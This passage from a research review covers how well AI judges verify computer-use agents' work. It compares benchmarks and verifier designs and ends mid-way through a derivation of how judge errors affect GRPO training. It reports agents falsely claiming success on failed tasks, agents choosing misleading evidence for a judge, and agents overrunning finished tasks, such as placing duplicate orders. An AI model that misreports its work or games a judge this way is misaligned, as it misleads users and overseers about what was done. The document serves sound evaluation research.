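Of the eight models tested with and without tools, four did better with tools and four did worse. Gemma could open screenshots to check the evidence, but it opened an average of only one per recording, although the median recording has 121 steps. The screenshot averages cover all 1,373 items.

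The software a judge ran in also affected its score. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in OpenAI's Codex but 51.2% in OpenHands, another coding-agent system. Direct and tool-using judges received different image sizes and instructions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of tools.

The difficulty split may also put open-weight models with tools at a disadvantage, because Lù and colleagues chose the hard items based on mistakes made by similar judges. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 7.2 points higher without tools than with them on the hard subset, but only 2.4 points higher on the easier one. GPT-5.5's gain from tools was more consistent, at 12.3 points on the hard subset and 8.2 on the easier one.

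The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools, was fairly strict, rejecting 90.0% of the failures but accepting only 71.8% of the successes. Qwen 3.6 27B without tools was lenient, accepting 93.8% of the successes and rejecting 61.5% of the failures. Opus 4.7 was nearly balanced, at 76.7% and 75.4%.

In one programming task, Opus rejected work that the reference label marked as a success, on the grounds that a copy of the code was not in the folder named in the instruction. The rejection was counted as an error, but if the copy was missing from that folder, the label is questionable, because other items in the benchmark fail over similarly small departures from the instruction.

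Screenshots were essential in *AgentHorizon*. In a separate test on 524 items, a judge given the instruction and action log but no screenshots had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. Given only the instruction and the final screenshot, it scored 49.1%, no better than guessing. Screenshots seemed less important in OSReward, where the text also included the agent's reasoning. *AgentHorizon* does not include the agent's reasoning, and a list of clicks and keystrokes often does not show what changed on the screen.

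### How far selection exaggerates the problem

Neither benchmark shows how often a judge would fail in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues deliberately raised the share of failures in OSReward-Hard to 70%. In *AgentHorizon*, the share of failures depends on how many matched recordings remained after the review. A judge's failure recall in practice depends on how many of an agent's failures are this hard to detect.

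The OSReward results allow a rough estimate. On failures outside the hard subset, the published rates imply a failure recall of about 96% for GPT-4o and 99% for Opus 4.8. Combining these figures with their results on the hard failures gives:

| Share of failures that are hard | GPT-4o failure recall | Claude Opus 4.8 failure recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 96% |
| 34%, as in OSReward | 69% | 89% |
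| 60% | 49% | 81% |

GPT-4o looks fairly reliable if most failures are obvious, but it accepts about half of all failures if most are hard. These figures apply to another agent only if its hard failures resemble those in OSReward.

Hard failures were less common in Wang and colleagues' collection of phone runs, which they did not select for difficulty. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, at least four of five existing judge designs gave the wrong verdict on 18 of 439 failures (4%). With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the number was 71 (16%). Qwen's errors came from ignored constraints, such as choosing the "nearest" car park, from partly finished work, and from screens that only superficially matched the request. GPT-5-mini also wrongly rejected 30 successes, so the runs that most judges misjudge are not always false successes.

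False claims of success can be much more common. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that work through text and software interfaces instead of a screen. In simulated customer service, the agent claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. These figures include claims that a careful reader could easily disprove, so they don't estimate how often a judge would be fooled.

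Another limitation of *AgentHorizon* is that its failures are competent human recordings of a different task. Real agents also get stuck in loops, crash, stop early or gradually lose track of the request, and they may describe their failures persuasively. A judge's score on swapped recordings doesn't show how well it handles those cases.

### What the two benchmarks have in common

Despite these differences, strong judges miss many visible errors in both benchmarks. No tested judge had both success recall and failure recall above 80% on either hard subset. A judge that scores well on easier runs may also score much lower on hard ones. For example, Qwen 3.6 27B with tools had a balanced accuracy of 93.6% on the easier *AgentHorizon* items but 70.4% on the hard ones.

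The errors are also similar because in both cases most of the work matched the request, and the judge had to notice one detail that did not. The documentary was real but not recent, and the logo was complete but had the wrong shape.

Trust in the agent's own account can explain some of the judges' errors in OSReward, but not those in *AgentHorizon*, whose recordings contain no reasoning or claims of success. Qwen 3.6 27B without tools still accepted 38% of the hard failures in *AgentHorizon*. Removing an agent's claims from the record would therefore not be enough to stop judges from accepting work that only looks finished.

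## Judges that gather their own evidence

If the agent's computer is still running, a judge can open the file, query the app's database or look in the settings menu instead of relying on the record of the agent's run. Several research groups built such judges between late 2025 and October 2026. The designs differ mainly in how the judge chooses what to check and what it does when it can't find enough evidence.

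### How VeriCUA investigates a run

VeriCUA, which Sun and colleagues at Google and the University of Hong Kong published in October 2026, starts work after the agent has stopped. Suppose a user asked an agent to add "Call the plumber" to a note and save it. The last screenshot shows the new line, and the agent reports that it saved the note. On a live machine, VeriCUA would proceed like this:

1. It inspects the context. It finds out which notes app is installed, where the app keeps its files and how its database is organised.
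2. It writes the requirements: the note must contain the new line, and the saved copy must contain it too. Each mandatory requirement has to follow from the instruction. The folder from the first step is only a place to look, so a note saved elsewhere can still pass.
3. It chooses checks, usually two per mandatory requirement, from different sources where possible. A fresh screenshot can show the text on the screen, while reading the file or database shows whether the app stored it.
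4. It marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. One supporting reading of stored data is enough for "met", but "unmet" takes two separate checks that both contradict the requirement.
5. It combines the marks by fixed rules. The run succeeds if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise, VeriCUA abstains.

If the saved file contains the line, the note passes. If neither the file nor the database contains it, the run fails. If the file lacks the line and VeriCUA finds no second source, it abstains, because the app may have stored the current version somewhere else. The stricter rule for "unmet" makes sense because a judge that looks in the wrong place will also find nothing.

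The agent's message doesn't prove that the note was saved, because the agent might write the same message after a save that silently failed. Sun and colleagues call such a message asserted evidence, as opposed to attested evidence, which is an observation of the task's actual state. The judge can use an asserted claim to decide which file to open, but not to mark a requirement as met. A screenshot from just before the agent clicked "Save" also counts as asserted evidence, since it shows only what the agent was about to do.

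The software around the model applies these labels and rejects any finding that cites a check the model never ran. The model still interprets what each check returned, so it can misread a file it did open.

In one AndroidWorld case, the user wanted one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. Two simpler judges accepted the run, but VeriCUA read the phone's media store, found the extra clips and rejected it. It follows instructions to treat a requested number as exact, although some users wouldn't mind two extra clips.

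### Results on live machines

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with two other judges, with all three running on Gemini 3 Flash. The first, a single-pass judge, reads the instruction and the final screenshot and answers in one word. The second, a generated checker, is a program that the model writes for the task and runs once, with full access to the machine. The reference labels come from the benchmarks' own checks. ScienceBoard, the third benchmark, tests agents on scientific desktop software.

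| Benchmark | Judge | False-positive rate | Success recall | Balanced accuracy | Runs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Single-pass judge | 15.4% | 69.7% | 78% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated checker | 16.9% | 84.8% | 83% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 87.9% | 90% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Single-pass judge | 27.9% | 75.0% | 74% | 100% |
| OSWorld | Generated checker | 25.9% | 78.1% | 76% | 100% |
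| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 71.3% | 79% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | Single-pass judge | 24.8% | 60.0% | 68% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated checker | 21.7% | 72.5% | 75% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 60.0% | 77% | 70% |

VeriCUA had by far the lowest false-positive rate on all three benchmarks. On AndroidWorld it also accepted the most true successes. On the other two it accepted fewer true successes than the generated checker, and its balanced accuracy was only two or three points higher. Much of its advantage there comes from being stricter.

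The single-pass judge is also a weak baseline because it receives only one frame. On ScienceBoard, it matched 72% of the labels. A judge that rejected every run would have matched 76%, since the agent succeeded on 23.7% of tasks.

Some of VeriCUA's apparent errors are probably mistakes in the benchmark. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of its 28 false positives on OSWorld to official checks that wrongly marked successful runs as failures. They don't make the same correction for the other two judges, which may have lost points on the same runs.

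### What abstaining costs

The table counts each abstention as a rejection, which makes VeriCUA right on 79.5% of the OSWorld runs. On the 78% of runs it decided, it was right 88.7% of the time.

The published rates imply that the judge abstained on about 79 of the 361 runs, including roughly 42 of the 46 successes it missed. It wrongly marked only about four successful runs as failures. Excluding abstentions raises its false-positive rate from 13.9% to about 17%, which is still well below the other judges' rates, although the runs it did decide were probably easier.

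A team collecting training examples can discard the undecided runs, but a benchmark's score depends on how they are handled. The agent's true success rate on OSWorld was 44%. Counting the undecided runs as failures gives 39%, and dropping them gives 50%.

Judges abstain less often when they have better access to the machine. When VeriCUA could inspect only the screen on AndroidWorld, it decided 45% of the runs and recognised 58% of the successes. When it could also read files and databases, it decided 82% and recognised 88%, with the same three false positives. Repeating the investigation also reduces abstentions, especially with a different kind of check. On a harder set of AndroidWorld runs, combining several passes, one of which could view images, raised the share of decided runs to 87%. The combined judge abstains if two passes reach opposite verdicts.

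### Investigating a recording

VeriCUA can also investigate stored runs, but with much less evidence available. It makes up to three passes through the recording, starting from the beginning to look for support and from the end to look for contradictions. It counts a requirement as met only if every completed pass finds support. When the passes don't settle a task, VeriCUA uses the verdict an ordinary single-call judge gave before the investigation, as it did on 23% of the WebArena runs.

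VeriCUA was more accurate than three other judges that Sun and colleagues ran on the same model:

| Stored runs | VeriCUA | Best of the three other judges |
|---|---|---|
| OSReward | 87.2% | 83.7% |
| OSReward-Hard | 70.4% | 65.7% |
| WebArena | 82.7% | 81.3% |
| AndroidWorld | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| OSWorld | 86.3% | 83.4% |

Two of those three judges were simplified versions that made fewer model calls than the originals. The paper's appendix has a more demanding comparison, with OSReward's own single-call judge, also running on Gemini 3 Flash. That judge was right on 87.0% of the full OSReward set, and its balanced accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 86.3% for VeriCUA. VeriCUA's investigation therefore gave no overall benefit on these recordings, although on the hard subset VeriCUA's balanced accuracy was three points higher. It used about 350,000 tokens (the units of text and image that a model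 processes) per run, roughly ten times as many as the three other judges combined.

The investigation is more useful for selecting reliable failure labels. On OSReward, the first verdicts labelled 625 runs as failures, and 83.8% of those labels were right. The investigation also labelled 179 of those runs as failures, and 92.7% of these labels were right. Keeping only those 179 runs discards more than two-thirds of the candidates, which could be acceptable to someone who needs clean examples of failure.

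### Starting with the record

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called VAGEN that starts with the evidence that is easiest to gather. A model first summarises what the agent did, leaving out the agent's plans and opinions. The judge reads this summary with the final screenshot and may give a verdict immediately. If it is unsure, it opens earlier screenshots. It runs commands or operates the machine's interface only if it is still unsure after that.

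In one run, a user wanted Ubuntu's "Do Not Disturb" mode on. The agent opened the right panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed, and the agent reported success. The judge couldn't tell from the screenshots before and after the click whether the switch had moved. It then noticed a notification on the live desktop, which was suspicious. It opened the notification panel and saw that the switch was off, confirmed this with several commands, and rejected the run.

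On OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of OSWorld, VAGEN agreed with human labels on 92.9% of runs. The best judge that only read the record of each run agreed on 84.7%. ProRe, an earlier judge that could also operate the machine, agreed on 87.3%. All three judges ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model as the agent. The published rates imply that VAGEN accepted about 11% of the failed runs and the best record-reading judge about 24%.

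VAGEN's lead depends partly on which labels are used. VAGEN scored 83.1% against the benchmark's unmodified scripts, and the best record-reading judge scored 78.1%. The researchers found no errors among the runs the scripts had passed. Two annotators then reviewed the runs the scripts had failed and agreed that 34 had succeeded. The human labels are probably more reliable, since scripts sometimes reject valid solutions.

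Without any access to the live machine, VAGEN's agreement with the scripts fell to 78.5%, about the same as the best record-reading judge. Agreement was 79.4% when only the ability to click through the interface was removed, and 82.0% when only commands and code were removed. Using the interface therefore mattered more for VAGEN than reading files, whereas file access made the larger difference for Google's VeriCUA.

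The difference probably arises because VeriCUA can look at the current screen but never clicks on anything, so it sees only what the agent left open, whereas VAGEN can open the menu that contains the answer.

### Checking one condition at a time

The judge in *Interactive Reward Agent*, from July 2026, reads the instruction and the first and last screenshots and lists the conditions that must hold. It then checks each one with commands, document-reading tools or the interface. If one source is inconclusive, it tries another. It never abstains, and it counts any condition it can't verify as unmet.

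The reward is the share of conditions met, and anything above 0.8 counts as success. A run that misses one condition therefore fails if there are five conditions (0.80) but passes if there are six (0.83). Under VeriCUA's rules, by contrast, a run fails if any mandatory requirement is unmet.

Access to the machine helped with all three underlying models:

| Model | Screenshots only | With tools |
|---|---|---|
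| GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 78.8% | 85.0% |

These are accuracies on GUI-RewardBench, whose tasks mostly depend on files and settings, so the gain would probably be smaller on tasks with visible results. With GPT-5.5, the judge accepted eight failures and rejected 34 successes. It was similarly cautious on 100 other runs with human labels, matching 94 of the labels. It accepted none of the 71 failures and rejected six of the 29 successes.

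Access to the interface alone did not always help. When Qwen3.6 could use the interface but had neither the list of conditions nor the other tools, it recognised far fewer successes than it did from screenshots. It probably could not find the evidence and took that as proof that the agent had failed.

### Learning what to check

A separate paper has the same name as Google's system. In *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a small judge to choose better checks and decide when to stop. The judge writes three to five requirements and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second model, the probe, investigates the unresolved ones on the live machine for at most two rounds of 15 steps.

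One task required speaker notes on every slide of a presentation. A single slide without notes proves failure, so the trained judge had the probe look for one. GPT-5.4, which followed the same procedure without the training, asked for a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. In another task, the user wanted a feature called Presenter Console turned off. The trained judge told the probe which menu to open, and the probe found the setting in two steps. When the request gave only the condition to check, the probe took nine steps and didn't find the setting.

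Larger models didn't solve this problem. Judges ranging from a four-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 averaged 68% to 70% agreement with the benchmarks' checks across desktop, phone and web tasks. Adding examples to the prompt changed this by about a point at most. Training the four-billion-parameter judge only on desktop tasks raised its average to 74.1%. It improved on all three platforms, though by only 1.3 points on the web.

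Wang, Lu and colleagues also ran VAGEN on the small model before any training. Its verdicts matched OSWorld's checks on 65.3% of runs, compared with 71.5% for a judge that only read screenshots. VAGEN's good results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore may not carry over to a model cheap enough for large training runs.

### Letting the agent collect the proof

*SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) has the agent itself find the evidence. After finishing a phone task, the agent selects the few steps that best prove its success, and the judge sees only those. If no step provides good proof, the agent can take another step to produce it. For example, after recording an expense, it can open the list of transactions to show the new entry.

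The agent may not submit its own account of its success as evidence, because training would reward it for leaving out failures. It can submit only the numbers of the steps it chooses, and software then copies each action and the resulting screen from the record. The judge must assume that anything not shown did not happen. It reads the evidence three times and accepts the run if it finds success at least twice.

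This keeps the judge's input short, averaging about 1.5 pieces of evidence by the end of training. But an agent can still mislead the judge through its choice of evidence, for example by submitting a genuine screenshot taken before it accidentally undid its own work.

Cai, Qin and colleagues report that the trained agents completed more tasks, but they didn't measure how often the judge was right. Qwen3-8B's success rate on the AndroidLab benchmark rose from 10.1% to 26.8% after it imitated stronger models' runs, before any training with the judge's verdicts. It reached 36.2% after that training. Another language model assigned the final scores. The agents and the judge worked from text descriptions of the screen, so the results don't show whether the method works with screenshots.

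### Access, time and disturbed evidence

All of these methods except VeriCUA's offline version need the machine as the agent left it, or at least an agent that is still running. That is feasible on a test system but often not on a live website. Saving a copy of the machine helps, and VeriCUA can restore one in about 15 seconds on AndroidWorld.

The investigation itself takes longer. In VeriCUA's first AndroidWorld tests, investigating a run took 97 seconds and 39,000 tokens, while the generated checker took 60 seconds and 16,000 tokens. At 97 seconds each, the 51,200 verdicts in the modest training run described earlier would take about 1,380 machine-hours, although many machines can work in parallel. With GPT-5.5, the *Interactive Reward Agent* judge used a median of 15,000 tokens, but a few long investigations raised the mean to 60,000. The screenshot-only version used 3,000. VAGEN took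 17 steps on average to check a desktop task that had taken the agent 28.

A judge's checks can also alter the state it is supposed to measure. The *Interactive Reward Agent* judge tried three times to close VLC to find out whether a setting would survive a restart. It missed the button each time and read the configuration file instead. If it had closed VLC, it might have destroyed evidence needed to check another requirement.

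In that study, the benchmark's scripts labelled 171 runs as successes when used to check the screenshot-only judges, but 152 after the GPT-5.5 judge had inspected the machines. Some of the difference may come from imperfect replays of the agents' actions. But the scripts ran after the judge, so if the judge had broken a finished task and then reported a failure, the study would have counted its verdict as correct.

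Google's VeriCUA has the strongest safeguards. It can use only a fixed list of read-only commands, and the software compares the stored data before and after the checks. VAGEN has weaker safeguards and can click. Cui and colleagues restricted it only in tests where it checked the same run several times on one machine. In those tests, they told it not to change anything and had a second model screen its actions. Its accuracy was only slightly lower without these restrictions, which suggests that it rarely did damage.

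### Stopping at the screenshot

A judge with tools may not use them, as Gemma showed in *AgentHorizon*. Wang, Lu and colleagues' trained judge has a reason to stop early, because its training rewards correct verdicts more when it reaches them without the probe:

| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved | −1.0 | −1.0 |

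If the judge has an 85% chance of being right from the screenshots alone, its expected reward for stopping is 0.85 × 1.0 − 0.15 × 0.7, or about 0.75. Even a probe that always led to the right verdict would earn only 0.7. The rewards therefore favour stopping whenever the judge is more than about 82% likely to be right. Abstaining is the worst choice, which is the opposite of the policy in Google's system.

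When this judge supplied the rewards for training another agent, it tried to use the probe for only 4.3% of its verdicts. It agreed with the benchmark's checks 81.4% of the time. At most 4.6% of its verdicts were wrong rejections and 0.4% were unresolved, so in at least 13% of cases it accepted a run that the benchmark had marked as failed. Some of those failures may be errors in the benchmark's scripts, and many runs probably didn't need a live check. But a failed run that looks successful makes a judge confident enough to stop before checking further. VAGEN has the same weakness, since it can give a verdict as soon as the final screenshot seems conclusive.

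## Agents that judge their own work while running

An agent or a separate judge can check the work before the run ends. If the attempt has failed, the agent can retry from where it stopped or start over.

### Stopping too early and carrying on too long

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines two stopping errors. In premature termination, the agent stops before the required end conditions hold. In a termination miss, the agent keeps acting after producing the final result.

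An agent that stops too early leaves the task undone, usually while reporting that it is complete, and one that continues after finishing can spoil a good result. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a test of desktop agents for blind users, one agent created the new Excel sheet the user wanted, then kept activating the same button and added more sheets. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) describes an agent that placed the right order on a copy of the freelance marketplace Fiverr and then placed another, so the user would have paid twice on the real site.

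In *Are We There Yet?*, stopping errors, including pointless repetition, affected 19% of the attempts that completed only part of a task. More steps don't necessarily help. When Lee and Choi (2026) raised the step limit for small agents in *CANDID*, fewer runs hit the limit but more ended in a false claim of success.

Stronger agents make false claims too. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent that fully solved 290 of 361 OSWorld tasks but ended 64 of its 71 failures with a claim of success. In one of these, it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" before declaring the task done. Of the runs that ended with a claim of success, 80.7% had succeeded, compared with 80.3% of all runs, so the claim was almost no help in telling successes from failures.

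### Checking by the same model

The most detailed measurements of self-checking come from agents that type commands instead of using a screen. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the machine as it stood then, and ran the official check on it.

After reaching a first solution, ten agents tested it in 99.5% of runs. They caught 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the errors they caught. When the tests found nothing wrong, the solution was right only 52% of the time. This is partly because few first solutions were right to begin with, about 31% as implied by the published rates. If 70% had been right, solutions that passed the tests would have been right about 85% of the time. The work after the first solution still raised average success by 25 points.

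*VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) builds self-checking into an agent that works from screenshots. The agent lists conditions that should be visible when the task is done and updates their status at every step. Once all of them seem to hold, the same model, in a separate call, rereads the instruction, the current screen and the recent steps. It has to find direct evidence for each condition, including visible confirmation of any save or send. The agent stops only if both checks pass. Otherwise it receives a list of the missing evidence and continues.

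Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, this agent succeeded on 71.7% of OSWorld tasks with the completion checks and 68.8% without them. The difference is about ten tasks, so chance could explain some of it.

Lee and Choi tried a simplified version of the final check with Qwen3-VL-30B, a much smaller model. The success rate fell from 35.3% to 34.2%. The check rejected only 15% of the false completions, and after 73% of rejections the agent again declared the task done. A small model may be unable to detect the problem or to act on the feedback, although the simpler design could also explain the result.

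One method needs no feedback. When the agent proposes to stop, the software samples four more next actions from the same model and lets the agent stop only if all four also propose stopping. With OpenCUA-7B and a limit of 100 steps, this raised success from 26.1% to 30.6% and cut false completions from 241 to 172 of the 361 tasks. However, 65 runs hit the step limit, up from 19. Requiring only a majority to agree raised success to just 27.2%, because most of the samples usually repeated the agent's mistake.

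### Whether shared blind spots weaken self-checking

A model that misread a setting while doing a task may misread it again when checking its work, whereas a different model might catch the mistake. There is fairly good evidence that a separate judge does better, but only weak evidence that this is because an agent repeats its own errors when checking.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, had Qwen3-VL-30B attempt each OSWorld task ten times and a judge pick one attempt. On average, 33.3% of attempts succeeded. The picked attempts succeeded 40.9% of the time when the same Qwen model was the judge and 51.5% of the time when GPT-5 was. But GPT-5 is a stronger model, so it would probably have been the better judge even if Qwen had no particular trouble seeing its own mistakes.

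A fairer test would have two similarly capable models judge their own runs and each other's. *Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) comes close to this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was eight points more accurate than GPT-4o on runs by OpenAI's Operator, but only two points more accurate on runs by Anthropic's agent. Blind spots shared by a judge and an agent from the same company would produce this pattern. However, Claude's lead was nine points on runs by UI-TARS, an agent from neither company, so GPT-4o did not do unusually badly on Operator's runs.

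Different models also make many of the same mistakes, as the OSReward judges did, so checking new evidence may help more than using a different model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. A second model that read the same plausible value could easily accept it too. The design in *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the verifier fresh screenshots and withholds the agent's reasoning. It also requires evidence that the agent made the change, so an agent can't take credit for a setting that was already correct.

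### Retrying after a rejection

In 2024, Pan and colleagues used their judges to trigger retries on WebArena with a method called Reflexion. If the judge rejected an attempt, the GPT-4 agent wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and tried again, for up to three rounds. The GPT-4V judge raised the agent's success rate from 15.6% by about 4.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 29%. The cheaper judge, which combined a captioner with Mixtral, raised it by about 2.5 points, a relative gain of 16%.

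Their preliminary analysis suggested that wrongly rejecting a completed task did more harm than wrongly accepting a failed one. Accepting a failed attempt left the result unchanged, but an agent that retried a task it had already completed nearly always ended up failing it.

Sumyk and Kosovan tested retries on desktop tasks. They wrote 30 tasks for each of 42 built-in macOS applications, 1,260 in total, and ran three agents on them. The judge read the instruction and the final screenshot and returned a verdict with a short reason. If the verdict was "not done", the agent received the reason and made one more attempt from the current screen.

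The five judges matched human labels on only 52% to 73% of runs, but their feedback still raised task success by an average of 27% in relative terms, and by up to 61%. The agents with the lowest starting success rates gained the most.

An imperfect judge can help because a retry changes the result only when the judge rejects a run:

net gain = failures rejected × chance of repair − successes rejected × chance of spoiling them

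Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds on 40. A retry fixes a failed task a third of the time and breaks a successful one half the time.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | No judge, retry everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 95% | 70% | 0% |
| Failures rejected | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Tasks retried | 32 | 66 | 100 |
| Failures repaired | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Successes spoiled | 1 | 6 | 20 |
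| Final successes | 49 | 52 | 40 |

The lenient judge correctly assesses only 68% of the first attempts but still produces a relative gain of 22%, close to Sumyk and Kosovan's average. The strict judge does better here but leads to twice as many retries.

The lenient judge does better if retries are more destructive. If a retry always spoiled a finished task, the lenient judge would end with 48 successes and the strict one with 46. The lenient judge also does better with a stronger agent. If the agent had first succeeded on 80 tasks and retries spoiled half of the finished ones, the lenient judge would raise the total to about 81, while the strict judge would lower it to 74. With these repair and spoiling rates, the strict judge lowers the total whenever more than 67% of the agent's first attempts succeed, and the lenient judge does so above 87%.

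Some of the measured gain may come from the second attempt itself rather than the judge's feedback. In Sumyk and Kosovan's study, feedback from every judge improved success, even feedback from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, whose accuracy was as low as 52% on one agent. A comparison with agents that received a generic instruction to check their work instead would separate the two effects.

### One verifier as hint, gate and teacher

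Sahu and Pandey used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a completion verifier for another agent, Holo3-35B. The verifier uses the instruction and the current screenshot to decide whether the task is complete, cites its evidence and recommends the next action. They tested it on copies of five websites and used each site's database to grade the final results.

At run time, the verifier's recommendation can serve as a hint to the agent. On Fiverr, a hint made the agent recognise that its order had gone through. On the job site Indeed, the agent wrongly believed the "Remote" filter was already on, and it ignored a correct hint even when the hint gave the exact coordinates to click.

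Sahu and Pandey then used the verifier's recommendations and verdicts to train the agent. They tested it on new runs, at moments when the verifier recommended a particular correction:

| Correction | Before training | After training, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after placing the order | 0% | 97% |
| Click the right form field | 0% | 71% |
| Click the "Remote" filter | 5% | 53% |
| Fill in a headline | 0% | 14% |

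Stopping is always the same action, so it is probably easier to learn than finding a location or composing text. Results for the filter ranged from 0% to 86% across training runs, so a single run could have led to almost any conclusion.

The 97% shows that the agent learned to stop, but it doesn't measure whether the agent can tell when to stop, because the test included only moments when the verifier recommended stopping. An agent that always stopped would score 100%. After training on only eight examples, the agent stopped some tasks before they were finished.

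To prevent this, the verifier can also act as a gate, so that the agent can stop only if the verifier agrees that the task is complete. In a small test of four models as verifiers, none marked any of the 14 unfinished tasks as complete. Claude recognised both finished tasks, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognised one each, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised neither. A verifier that misses finished tasks would keep the agent working and could cause the over-run that the gate is meant to prevent, but two finished tasks are far too few to measure that risk.

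The database checks showed a clear gain only on LinkedIn, where the agent had learned to type a missing note. The trained agent completed 8 of 20 attempts there, and the untrained one completed 0 of 15. On Fiverr, where the agent had learned to stop, both versions completed 2 of 5 attempts. The untrained agent happened not to continue past the end of the task in those attempts, so the training had nothing to correct. The study therefore doesn't show that learning to stop raises task success.

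### Choosing among several attempts

An agent can make several separate attempts at a task and keep the one it judges best, instead of retrying on top of a rejected attempt. If it wrongly rejects a successful attempt, it may discard that work but won't damage it with further actions.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' Behavior Judge first turns each attempt into a short narrative. For every step, a model reads the screenshot before the action, the action itself and a screenshot taken three seconds later, then describes what changed. For clicks and drags, the model also gets a marker at the target and a close-up of the result. The judge then reads all the narratives together, along with each attempt's first and last screenshots, and picks one attempt.

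This method scored 72.6% on OSWorld with five attempts each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, slightly above the human reference of 72.4%. With ten attempts from GPT-5 alone, it scored 69.9%, compared with 62.6% for an average attempt.

Comparing attempts may be easier than judging one alone because the differences show the judge where to look. If only one of two narratives includes a file being saved, the judge has a reason to check whether the task required saving. Leniency also matters less, because a judge that overrates every attempt by the same amount will still rank them correctly.

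An experiment with ten GPT-5 Mini attempts per task supports this:

| How the attempt was chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Average attempt | 49.8% |
| WebJudge, scoring each attempt separately | 50.4% |
| Comparison of screenshots | 56.0% |
| Comparison of narratives | 60.2% |

A little over half of the improvement over WebJudge seems to come from comparing attempts, and the rest from the narratives. But WebJudge scored attempts from 1 to 5 and broke ties at random, so a finer scale might have narrowed the gap.

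Comparison also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of research agents and found them less accurate at picking the one sound attempt from a group than at telling a sound attempt from a flawed one in a pair. With more flawed attempts in the group, the judge has more chances to choose one that looks plausible.

### What selection cannot fix

In the GPT-5 experiment, 159 of the 361 tasks had both successful and failed attempts. The judge picked a successful attempt on 78% of these, compared with about 62% for a random choice, based on the published rates. On roughly 74 other tasks, all ten attempts failed, so even a perfect judge could not have raised the score above about 79%.

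Human reviewers rechecked the cases among the 159 tasks where the judge disagreed with OSWorld's scripts. They found that the scripts had rejected some valid results, and correcting these raised the judge's measured accuracy on the tasks to 93%. The reviewers did not recheck cases where the judge and the scripts agreed, so the review could raise this figure but not lower it.

Using attempts from different models makes it more likely that at least one will succeed, because the models fail on different tasks, but using more models doesn't always improve the final result. With one attempt from each of four models, at least one attempt succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, and the judge chose a successful attempt on 68.4%. With two attempts each from GPT-5 and Opus, those figures were 79.1% and 71.6%.

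The narratives also introduce errors. In one case, the model recorded a photo's vibrance setting as 17 instead of −17. In another, the user wanted to hide spreadsheet rows containing "N/A". One attempt did this with code and checked the result. The other attempt's code also worked, but the agent didn't detect this and kept clicking through menus. The judge chose the second attempt, apparently because the extra clicks made its narrative fuller and more convincing.

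Ten attempts with GPT-5 also cost about $7 per task, not including judging, and each attempt needs its own copy of the starting state. Making these copies is easy on a test machine but not with a real inbox or shopping cart, and ten attempts in a real inbox could send ten emails.

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) uses a model to predict what each action would do. The agent makes its attempts in this simulation, and only the highest-scoring one runs for real. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, GPT-5.4's real success rate rose from 52% with one simulated attempt to 65% with 16. The method depends on accurate predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that a save will work, the highest-scoring attempt can fail when it runs for real.

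## What judge errors do to a learning agent, in theory

Retrying a task or choosing among attempts can improve one result, but it leaves the agent's model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so a judge's errors can affect how the agent handles later tasks.

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and the judge gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. It makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. For example, if the judge accepts 4 of 16 attempts, each accepted attempt scores +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If it accepts all 16 or none, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing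 from that task.

### Random errors

Suppose the judge accepts any failed attempt with the same probability a, its false-positive rate, and rejects any successful one with the same probability b, its false-negative rate. The true reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A failure then has an expected judged reward of a, and a success has 1 − b. One formula, which El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, also derive, covers both cases:

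expected judged reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

The first term is the same for every attempt, so subtracting the group's average removes it. The expected difference between a success and a failure shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b. This factor equals the sum of the two recalls minus 1, or twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

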